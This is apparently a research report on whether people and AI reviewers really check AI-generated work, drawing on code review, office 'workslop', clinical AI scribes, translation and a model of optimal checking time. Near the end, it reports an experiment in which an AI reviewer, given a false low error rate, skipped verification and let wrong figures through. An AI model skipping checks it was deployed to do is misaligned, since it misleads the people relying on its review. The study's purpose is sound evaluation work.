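There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each one did about 11% more commented reviews on average and gave nearly twice as many silent approvals. The paper's monthly medians look similar. Commented reviews stayed flat at about three per reviewer, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

The study didn't record how many minutes reviewers spent. Suppose a commented review takes 20 minutes and a silent approval takes two. Each reviewer's total time would then have risen by about a fifth, while human review time per pull request would have fallen from 8.8 minutes to 5.1. On those assumptions, reviewers took on some of the extra work, but much of the checking that the old standard would have required either went to software or didn't happen.

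Silent approvals, like the approvals in Claude Code's logs, don't show how closely anyone read what they approved. The trends also cover the whole company, with no comparison group, and late in the period the company began letting AI approve some changes. So the figures can't show how much reviewers would have cut back without that policy.

In public projects, by contrast, human review of pull requests written by AI agents became more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025, more than half of these pull requests that were merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the level for human-written pull requests, about 14%.

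Their results depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. For this report's purposes, the developer is plainly the AI user, so their review time counts as the user's own checking, not as checking passed to other people.

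### Days of waiting and minutes of reading

Suppose a reviewer reads a change for ten minutes on Monday, asks a question, gets an answer on Wednesday, and spends five more minutes before approving it on Thursday. The review lasted three days and took 15 minutes of work. If the reviewer's queue doubles, the review might last six days but still take 15 minutes of work.

He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. The extra comments suggest that reviewers put slightly more effort into each pull request, but most of the extra time could be waiting.

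A shorter wait can mean less checking. At the peak in 2025, the company's slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold then fell because more changes bypassed the slow queue for human review. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before volumes rose.

Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports a far larger increase in review time. Its *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest. It reports that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and the average by 199.6%.

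Those times come from work-management tools such as Jira, which record how long a task has a particular status. A task marked "in review" on Friday evening gains two days of review time over the weekend even if nobody opens it. Faros treats the increase as a sign that reviewers are working harder and that senior engineers face a "tax". That may be true, but the recorded times don't show how long anyone spent reviewing.

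*Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), repeats the number without that detail, listing "code-review time up +441%" beside METR's 19% slowdown. METR measured minutes of work, while Faros measured calendar time. A reader who took the Faros figure as a measure of effort would conclude that a review that used to take ten minutes of work now takes 54.

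There are other reasons to be cautious about Faros's figures. Teams probably used AI most in the later quarters, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed over the two years. Faros published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use. It also recommends that companies track the kinds of data its product collects. Faros says it previously found a 91% rise in review time, but it warns against reading a precise trend into the two datasets.

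### Did review cope, or do reverts miss the damage?

Developers revert a change when they undo it after merging, usually because it broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at the company studied by He and colleagues.

Review may have remained adequate. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or people may have saved their comments for the risky changes. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-authored change.

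But a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to one change and decides to remove that change entirely. Developers can instead repair a defect with a small fix, and some defects stay hidden for months. The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts grows. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer were up 1.4 times, while total pull requests per developer were up 1.8 times.

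Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. Some of these may be old bugs that AI made easier to fix, but the researchers had no issue-tracker data to check this. Their follow-up test counted only fixes by the developer who had written the AI-assisted change, so it would miss repairs by colleagues, which are the kind of work that a user passes on.

The share of pull requests with review comments fell from 39% to 21%, while the revert rate barely changed. Either most of the lost comments hadn't been preventing reverts, or the revert rate is too insensitive to show the loss. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly but that they can't rule out hidden costs. That seems right, because a flat revert rate is poor evidence that the remaining review was sufficient.

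Faros reports that incidents, meaning failures in live software, rose by 242.7% per pull request. That would support the pessimistic reading, but other figures in the same report imply a much smaller rise. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%. If the number of developers was constant, incidents per pull request rose by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162). Different teams may have supplied the data for each measure, but the larger figure needs more explanation than Faros gives.

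### Much more code, slightly more software

If reviewers are a bottleneck, AI should increase the amount of code more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' activity changed.

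| Effect of adopting | Commits | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +36% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +109% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents working on their own | +34% | +14% | Not measured |
| All three, rounded | +180% | +50% | +30% |

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because only the commits figure includes the effect of agents working on their own. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

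Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and the effort stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily that output can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. With these values, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by only 43%, and even unlimited code would raise it by at most 59%, because the stage still needs human effort.

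The human effort in this model includes design and coordination as well as review, so the fit doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. The model, which the researchers call highly stylized, also assumes that θ and σ are the same at every stage.

Several things besides review could hold down the number of releases. A team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each one. Releases also take time, and the estimates cover only the first 30 weeks after adoption. Some of the code may never have been meant for release. In the JetBrains survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 59% of technical respondents said the week's work with coding agents had produced "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Wordy AI code inflates the number of lines, but it is a weaker explanation for the rise in commits, which didn't get smaller.

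App store data suggest another limit. Before agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month, and by April 2026 the number had risen to about 100,000. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of each month's new apps during their first three months. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but a shortage of code reviewers doesn't explain why they have so few users, because they had already got past whatever checking their makers did.

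### Polished work that colleagues have to repair

Offices seldom keep review records like those of software teams, so the evidence about office work comes mostly from surveys. The best-known survey is about "workslop", AI-generated work such as memos, reports and emails that "appears polished but lacks real substance" and leaves the reader to do the thinking (researchers quoted in Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025).

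The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that about 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and that each piece took them nearly two hours to deal with. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents received it from people who reported to them and 16% from people above them.

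The researchers combined these times with the salaries people reported and estimated a cost of $186 a month per employee, or over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. The two figures roughly agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40% of employees who receive workslop, which gives $8.9 million a year. Applied to all 10,000 employees, it would give $22.3 million. The average cost across all employees is therefore about $74 a month.

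Even most of that cost may not be due to AI. According to AB magazine, the nearly two hours are only "about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI". By that estimate, AI accounts for roughly a sixth of the time, or about $31 of the $186, and the rest is what colleagues' poor work would have cost anyway. AI's share would be higher if it also makes poor work more common, which a single survey can't show.

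All of these figures rest on self-reports, and recipients also had to guess whether a document came from AI. In BetterUp's figures, 54% of recipients said workslop annoyed them and 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy. That annoyance could easily inflate their estimates of lost time. BetterUp also calls workslop a leadership problem and sells coaching for leaders.

The JetBrains survey is useful because it covers, within one company, both the time AI saves its users and the time their colleagues spend handling the output. Of the 299 people who answered the question, 55% had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among others. Technical staff said their own coding agents saved them a median of 10 hours a week. Taken at face value, these figures mean that handling colleagues'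 material cancels about a sixth of the time saved.

That fraction is only a rough guide. It is an average divided by a median, the two figures come from different groups of respondents, and both are self-reports. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* also doesn't report how long people would have spent on the same material if colleagues had written it themselves. Still, if the answers are even roughly right, displaced work reduces the savings at JetBrains but doesn't eliminate them.

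Recipients could check more efficiently if they knew which parts came from AI, but senders have a reason not to tell them. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people who disclose their AI use can lose others' trust and seem less competent. Recipients who don't know which parts came from AI must check everything or risk missing errors.

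### Costs for courts, teachers and clients

Inside a company, the person who saves time and the person who loses it have the same employer, who could add up the hours. *AI Debt* (2026) extends the argument to people outside the company, including judges, teachers and clients. It adapts the idea of "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Someone who produces a document faster than they validate it creates an obligation to check and repair it, which the analogy treats as a debt with a principal and an interest rate.

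In Lijo's example, the principal would be the quick analyst's 28 minutes of skipped checking and fixing. The interest would be the extra time people need once the wrong figures have spread to other documents. Unlike an ordinary borrower, the person who skips the checking often leaves other people to make up for it. A software team that takes shortcuts usually has to work with its own code later, so it has some reason to limit them. But a lawyer who files a brief without checking its citations leaves that work to the judge's staff and the opposing lawyer.

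Suppose a lawyer saves an hour by not checking citations. If the court and the opposing lawyer each spend an extra hour looking for cases that don't exist, that saved hour has taken two hours of other people's time. A teacher may have to trace the invented references in a student's essay, and a client may pay for a report and then pay someone else to verify it.

Some of this time isn't extra, because opposing lawyers look up citations anyway and teachers have always had to mark weak essays. Passing on a check can also be sensible when a specialist can do in five minutes what would take the user an hour. *AI Debt* is a conceptual article with a review of evidence, and it doesn't estimate how many hours recipients lose in total.

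Its proposals would return some of the checking to the person who used the AI. They include automated citation tests, checks that a document must pass before it goes out, and rights for its recipients. Citation tests look the most promising, because software can establish in seconds whether a case exists. A person still has to judge whether the case supports the lawyer's argument, and the court has to do this if the lawyer doesn't.

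## Do reported and measured checking differ outside software?

Reported and measured checking do differ outside software, but not always in the same direction. Clinicians tend to report more relief from AI than the time savings in their record systems would suggest. Translators in an early study underestimated the time that machine output saved them. The studies of science and teaching described below did not compare estimated time with measured time.

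Medicine has the most useful data, because hospital record systems log when clinicians open, edit and send text, and hospitals often survey the same people. Even there, researchers rarely measure checking time separately. The logs combine it with writing time, and the surveys mostly cover burden or documentation as a whole.

### Drafted replies swap writing for reading

Some hospitals have a language model draft answers to patients' messages. The clinician sees the draft beside the message and can start from it or from a blank reply.

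*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study of AI-drafted replies at the University of California San Diego. About half of the 52 physicians who volunteered, chosen at random, got drafts immediately, and the rest got them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians who hadn't volunteered served as a comparison group. In logs of 10,679 replies, drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (confidence interval 5.2% to 41%) and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance.

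The median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31 in the group that got drafts first. This increase probably understates the added checking time, because the log stops counting reading time when the physician clicks to start a reply. In one example, the draft suggested an X-ray or physical therapy for a patient's elbow pain. The physician kept only the opening and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much. The log can't separate the time spent spotting that problem from the time spent typing a better answer.

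A later study from the Netherlands, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found the same exchange of writing for reading:

| Median time | Blank reply | Draft, at least 10% kept | Draft, less than 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds | 171 seconds |

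The difference between the totals could be due to chance. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for different kinds of message than the ones they answered without them. Still, reading a draft and then discarding most of it clearly takes time.

### Less burden in the same number of minutes

In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) combined logs with surveys. They followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023 and compared the results with an earlier five-week period. The average time to read and answer a message was essentially unchanged, at 260 seconds before and 268 after. But among the 73 clinicians who completed both surveys, average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion also fell.

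Before the pilot, these clinicians tended to agree that drafts would save time. They agreed about as much afterwards, although the log showed no time saved.

The clinicians may have been right about the drafts they used. On average, they used only 20% of the drafts available to them. If each draft they used saved 30 seconds, replies with a draft available would have been six seconds faster on average, which is too little for a study of this size to detect.

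The reported relief is also harder to explain because clinicians used so few drafts. The average clinician used 8.6 in five weeks, yet reported task load fell by almost a quarter. The survey respondents may have used more drafts than their colleagues, or found them helpful to read even when they wrote their own replies. There was no comparison group, so the fall could also reflect enthusiasm for the pilot or an easier few weeks at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a similar mismatch across hospital pilots, where time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt less burdened.

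The evidence from AI scribes is stronger. These tools record a patient's visit and draft the clinical note, which the clinician reviews and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two scribes or to work as usual. The table shows each scribe's effect compared with working as usual, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Scribe | Time writing notes | Task load (0–400 scale) |
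|---|---|---|
| Microsoft DAX Copilot | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Nabla | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |

Physicians using DAX reported a clearly lower task load, but their note-writing time hardly changed. Nabla reduced note-writing time, but its users reported no greater drop in task load than DAX users did. The trial can't rule out a modest time saving from DAX, and the physicians knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their survey answers. It is still good evidence that a tool can make work feel less demanding without saving much time.

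An AI scribe can make a physician's work feel easier without saving time. It can spare the physician from having to remember a conversation while typing it up, even if checking the draft takes as long as writing the note did. The physician or the hospital would be wrong to treat that relief as time saved. If the hospital books extra patients on that assumption, the physician could lose the relief.

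Larger studies suggest that scribes do usually save some time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a 2026 study across five institutions that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have spent slightly more time on other record work. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks the savings are too small to explain all of the drop in burnout that earlier studies found.

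Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a randomized trial found time savings of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and lower exhaustion. But *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty.

### Right as a group, unreliable one by one

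Most of the 252 physicians mentioned earlier felt that an AI scribe saved them time, and as a group they were right. The original paper, Adler-Milstein and colleagues' *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), reports that logged documentation time fell by 22% across the wider sample of 310 physicians, from 22.2 minutes per scheduled clinic hour to 17.3. But the physicians' sense of saving time had no overall link to the measured change.

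The scribe may not have caused the whole 4.9-minute reduction. In the weeks after adoption, each additional 10% of visits with the scribe was associated with about half a minute less documentation per clinic hour. At the average level of use, 58.7% of visits, that would account for about 2.9 of the 4.9 minutes.

The physicians' answers were much less informative about individuals. According to the researchers' model, a physician whose documentation time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly decreases" it. For a physician who saved 20 minutes per clinic hour, nearly all of the average documentation time at the start, the chance was only 42.5%.

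There may still be a link between time saved and survey answers, because at one end of the confidence interval, a 20-minute saving would more than triple the odds of a more favourable answer. The survey also offered only five answers, from a significant increase to a significant decrease, so nobody can calculate a perception gap in minutes.

Even so, a hospital shouldn't use such answers to decide which physicians have time to spare.

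### Two hours a week that the log doesn't show

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing reported and logged hours. The researchers asked 79 clinicians in Hawaii, before and after a three-month scribe pilot, how long they spent in the record system outside clinic hours each week. The number who said eight hours or more fell from 25 to 6, the number who said four to seven fell from 18 to 11, and the number who said three or less rose from 36 to 62.

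Exact averages weren't published for the three groups, so the table uses assumed averages of 9, 5.5 and 1.5 hours. It also converts the logged minutes to a week with five clinic days.

| Weekly record work outside clinic hours | Reported, all 79 clinicians | Logged, 45 frequent scribe users |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| With the scribe | 2.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Saving | 2.2 hours | 0.3 hours |

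The logged saving, about 18 minutes a week, could be due to chance. The reported saving is roughly seven times as large, and most of the gap comes from the answers people gave before they had the scribe. They may have overstated a burden they hoped the pilot would relieve.

However, the survey and the log measured different things. The log excludes weekday work between 7 a.m. and 5:30 p.m., so if a clinician sees the last patient at 4 p.m. and writes notes until 5:30, the log doesn't count those 90 minutes of work outside clinic hours. Some of the missing saving could be in the hours the log excludes.

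In the note-writing log, frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes across all hours, or 68 minutes over five days. Even if that entire saving came outside clinic hours, it would be about half of the reported 2.2 hours. The clinicians therefore probably overestimated the saving, unless the scribe also reduced other kinds of record work. Harvey and colleagues suggest misjudgment as one explanation, but also note that the survey covers everyone, while the log results cover only frequent users.

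*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* also found no drop in logged off-hours record work, which stayed at about 39 minutes, even though time in notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. In both studies, notes became 5% to 7% longer, which leaves more text to check.

### A correct note can leave no checking time at all

The largest apparent gap between reported and logged time per document comes from Sweden, though much of it may not be real. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) asked 177 clinicians how long a typical note took. The clinicians' estimates averaged 6.7 minutes without the scribe and 4.7 with it. The scribe's log showed a median editing time of 93 seconds, so they seem to have overestimated threefold.

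But the 4.7-minute estimate is an average, not a median. Logged editing time averaged 226 seconds (3.8 minutes), which is much closer to the estimate. That figure covers all 1,295 users, not only those who answered the survey.

The two measures also cover different work. The researchers interpret the clinicians' estimates as including prescriptions, referrals and other steps in the record system. The log covers only the time from the first edit in the scribe's window to the last, so it includes any interruptions between edits but leaves out reading done before the first edit or after the last.

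Of the 376,596 notes in the original data, 138,196 (37%) had no edits. Sanmark and colleagues excluded them because they couldn't tell whether clinicians had accepted these notes, discarded them or edited them elsewhere. The exclusion makes sense in a study of editing, but it leaves out every check that ended without a correction.

The clinicians' estimates of the time they saved were more closely related to how easy they found the tool than to how long they spent editing. Those who found it easy reported saving about four minutes more per note than those who didn't, although only about 15 people didn't find it easy. Each extra minute of editing was associated with a reported saving only 22 seconds smaller, and that link could be due to chance. This fits the idea from the laboratory experiments that easy work feels quick. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the scribe,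 but the person who ran the analysis doesn't.

An observer can record work that happens between edits. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), trained observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. Documentation took 5.3 minutes without an AI scribe and 4.5 with one, including the time to review, correct and transfer the draft. Total time per patient barely changed. The observers didn't time reviewing separately, and nobody asked the clinicians for their own estimates.

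For clinicians who use ordinary chatbots, self-reports may be the only evidence of how much they check. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70% of AI outputs line by line. Those who trusted AI more reported checking less, but there was no log of how much any of them actually checked.

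### Translators made the opposite mistake

Translators were correcting machine output, which they call post-editing, long before chatbots existed. In *Perception vs Reality*, Gaspari, Toral and colleagues (2014) had 20 experienced media professionals post-edit some texts and translate others by hand, between English and both German and Dutch. The participants felt that post-editing was slower in all four directions, but when timed, it was faster from Dutch to English and slightly faster from English to German.

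In half of the cases, the translators underestimated how much the machine helped, whereas the developers in METR's study and the Hawaiian clinicians overestimated it. Confusing effort with time could explain both errors, since a translation full of irritating mistakes, which the older systems often produced, will seem slow to correct. The study didn't test this explanation, and professional pride or dislike of the work could have had the same effect.

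Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *Correlations of Perceived Post-Editing Effort with Measurements of Actual Effort*, asked people to rate how much work machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese would need. The raters often disagreed, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the effort that post-editing then took. The sample was small, but the result suggests that having people skim the output first may not be a reliable way to plan checking time.

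Neither study shows how translators judge today's language models. These models' output reads much more smoothly, so the translators' error may have changed direction. Mistakes are harder to notice in a translation that sounds natural, and checking it may feel easier than it is.

### Biologists knew what they checked, but nobody timed them

Spatial biologists study where cells and molecules lie within tissue. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) recorded ten of them as they analysed their own data for about an hour with Claude Science, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs analysis code. Afterwards, they rated how much they had relied on different kinds of evidence to judge the results.

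The participants' ratings put five kinds of evidence in the same order as the recordings did: images first, then the AI's explanations, plots, code and the comments of a built-in AI reviewer. People can apparently remember what they looked at, at least right after a session in which researchers asked them to think aloud.

Of the participants' 201 inspections, 104 were brief glances, 75 were close examinations and 22 were return visits to the same result. Participants considered inspection essential in 75 of their 100 ratings of different stages of the work. As in Sonar's survey of developers, someone could truthfully report checking a result after only glancing at it.

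Some of the effort went into getting the output into a form they could check. One biologist wanted to see the AI's cell boundaries in napari, an image viewer that many in the field use. The AI's script for opening the viewer failed repeatedly, and the biologist got a working view 24 minutes after the first failure. Those 24 minutes were a large part of an hour-long session, and in a survey the biologist could reasonably have called them checking, debugging or neither.

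The same participant noticed some unusually large cells but attributed them to the tissue rather than to the unsuitable method the AI had chosen for finding cell boundaries. Another participant suspected an error, compared the output with the raw image and found that the AI was right.

### Half an hour for a week's teaching material

For teaching, the only evidence is one unaudited, self-reported estimate. In the university course described in *Verified, not generated*, a graduate teaching assistant checked AI-generated study material before students saw it. The teaching assistant estimated that producing and verifying each weekly set took about 30 minutes, most of it checking. Over five weeks, that comes to 2.5 hours, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students.

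Half an hour per set looks rather low. Each set contained a ten-minute podcast, a list of frequently asked questions and a study guide with model answers. Playing the podcast once at normal speed leaves 20 minutes to generate the material, read the two documents, compare everything with the course slides and replace anything vague or wrong. Listening to a new version of the podcast would take another ten minutes.

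An assistant who knew the course well might have managed it by listening at a higher speed or checking a transcript. But even if the work took twice as long as estimated, it would total five hours, or about 3.5 minutes per student, because one person's check served the whole class.

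## How much of the missing cost is checking that never took place?

Timing the teaching assistant with a stopwatch would have shown how long the checks took, but not how long they should have taken. When someone skips a check, the recorded time falls, so even a perfect record understates how long careful oversight takes.

No study has measured what share of the necessary checking people skip in ordinary work. Lijo's model can be used to calculate that share for a single task. In the example below, a worker who trusts the AI too much skips 93% of the necessary checking.

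### The best time to stop checking

The model borrows from search theory, which naval researchers developed in the 1940s to plan searches for hidden targets. It uses four quantities:

- q is the probability that the AI's draft contains an error.
- k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error found during checking.
- c is the time an error costs if it escapes, including the work of undoing its consequences.

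In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes. Suppose also that 10% of drafts contain an error.

A worker who searches steadily, with no idea where the error might be, has the same chance of finding it in each new minute. The chance of having found it after V minutes is:

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k)

With k = 5, the worker finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. The expected cost of checking, repairs and escaped errors together is:

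V + q × s(V) × R + q × (1 − s(V)) × c

One more minute of checking costs a minute. It also reduces the expected cost of errors by q(c − R)/k × exp(−V/k). At the start, that is a saving of 11.8 minutes for each minute of checking (0.10 × 590 ÷ 5). The return shrinks as the search goes on, and the worker should stop when another minute of checking saves only one minute. That happens at:

V = k ln(q/q\*), where q\* = k/(c − R)

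If the error rate is below q\*, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile. In the example, q\* is 0.85% (5 ÷ 590), so a well-informed worker checks for 12.3 minutes (5 × ln 11.8).

At the best checking time, the share of drafts that still contain an error is q\*, however often the AI makes errors. If a better AI makes errors in 1% of drafts instead of 10%, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Better AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate drops below q\*.

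This makes checking times hard to interpret. Fifty seconds of checking is right for the better AI and far too little for the worse one, but an activity log would look the same in both cases.

### What too much trust costs

Suppose the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts, but the worker believes the rate is 1%. The worker checks for 0.8 minutes, which would be sensible if that were true.

| Average per task | Well-informed worker | Worker who believes 1% |
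|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Repairs | 0.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Cost of escaped errors | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
| Total | 18.3 minutes | 51.8 minutes |
| Drafts handed over with an error | 0.85% | 8.5% |

The trusting worker finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner but lets through ten times as many errors and uses 33.5 more minutes of everyone's time. Over 100 tasks, an accurate log would show less than an hour and a half of checking, when the right amount was more than 20 hours.

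More generally, someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per task, as long as they still do some checking. Someone who trusts the drafts too little loses much less time. A worker who believes that every draft contains an error would check for 23.9 minutes and lose only 7.0 minutes per task.

Total cost is lowest when the worker checks each draft for 12.3 minutes. A stricter standard of letting through only one error in 1,000 drafts would require 23 minutes per draft.

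### Where the model breaks down

In the model, a draft has at most one error that matters, and repairs always work. Lijo acknowledges that real errors come in batches and that a repair can leave something wrong. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would add repair time without catching any errors.

The detection formula is doubtful too. If people find the easy errors first, the chance of finding another falls as the search goes on, but it could also rise as they get to know the material. When Lijo tried both patterns, the simple formula for checking time no longer worked and the share of escaped errors was no longer constant. Still, too much trust made the work faster and worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and no slower and no better in the other.

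The worker in the model also keeps checking for the planned time even after finding an error. If the worker stops at the first error, escaped errors fall slightly as the AI gets worse, from 0.84% of drafts when the AI's error rate is 2% to 0.60% when it is 30%. Some searches can also be completed, and once someone has compared every figure in a brief with its source, there may be no errors left to miss.

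The least realistic assumption is probably that workers care as much about other people's lost time as about their own. Suppose an escaped error wastes 600 minutes in total, but the person who let it through loses only 60 of them. For that person, q\* is 10% (5 ÷ 50), so a draft with a 10% chance of error isn't worth checking at all. The expected total loss is then 60 minutes per task instead of 18.3, even though the worker knows the error rate exactly.

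In an essay on AI and incentives, Fahn and Li argue, without presenting data, that firms encourage this by rewarding visible documents while the work of verifying them goes unseen. If they are right, telling people the AI's true error rate would help those who trust it too much, but not those who know the risk and leave the checking to others.

### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief.

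Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5% (27 ÷ 600).

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. It checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, and everything in every review at 10% and above. The model had predicted that checking would increase gradually.

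In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it never skipped its lookups and caught every error. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors, based on the time values in the instructions.

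A warning to treat the claimed error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment shows that a false reliability figure can lead an AI reviewer that follows its instructions to skip checking. This is narrow evidence even for AI reviewers, because by the calculation in the instructions, skipping the check was the right choice at a 3% error rate (18 minutes of expected losses against 27 minutes of checking). The experiment doesn't test people, who get tired and seldom have an error rate or set figures for the time that checks and missed errors take.

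### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

The best-known human evidence comes from 758 BCG consultants, who worked either without AI or with the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave 373 of them a business case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. The consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Details in the interview notes changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed.

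| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a lesson in using it | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI worked faster than those without it but were wrong more often. Those who also had a lesson in writing prompts were the fastest and the most often wrong, although the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

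The coherence scores came from graders who didn't know the right answer. They preferred the AI-assisted recommendations even among the wrong ones, so a client or manager might find these errors harder to spot.

Lijo calculates that using AI for this task saved time overall only if a wrong recommendation took less than about 48 minutes to correct. A company that invested in the wrong brand would almost certainly lose more time than that.

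This is the pattern the model predicts for people who trust AI too much, but there are other explanations. The researchers timed only the task as a whole, and some of the saved minutes must have come from faster writing. The consultants may have cared less than usual because no client depended on the answer, though BCG linked performance to recognition that could affect bonuses. Some may have checked GPT-4's reasoning and found it convincing. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the stakes or tell people the AI's error rate.

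The other 385 consultants did product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, and those with AI worked faster and produced better answers, so the trial doesn't show that AI generally makes consultants careless. Today's models would probably get the original business case right, but the same problem can arise wherever an AI fails at something its users expect it to do well.

### Why people check less

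In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about checking. They asked 2,784 people to review emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to enter the correct ones. Those who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures.

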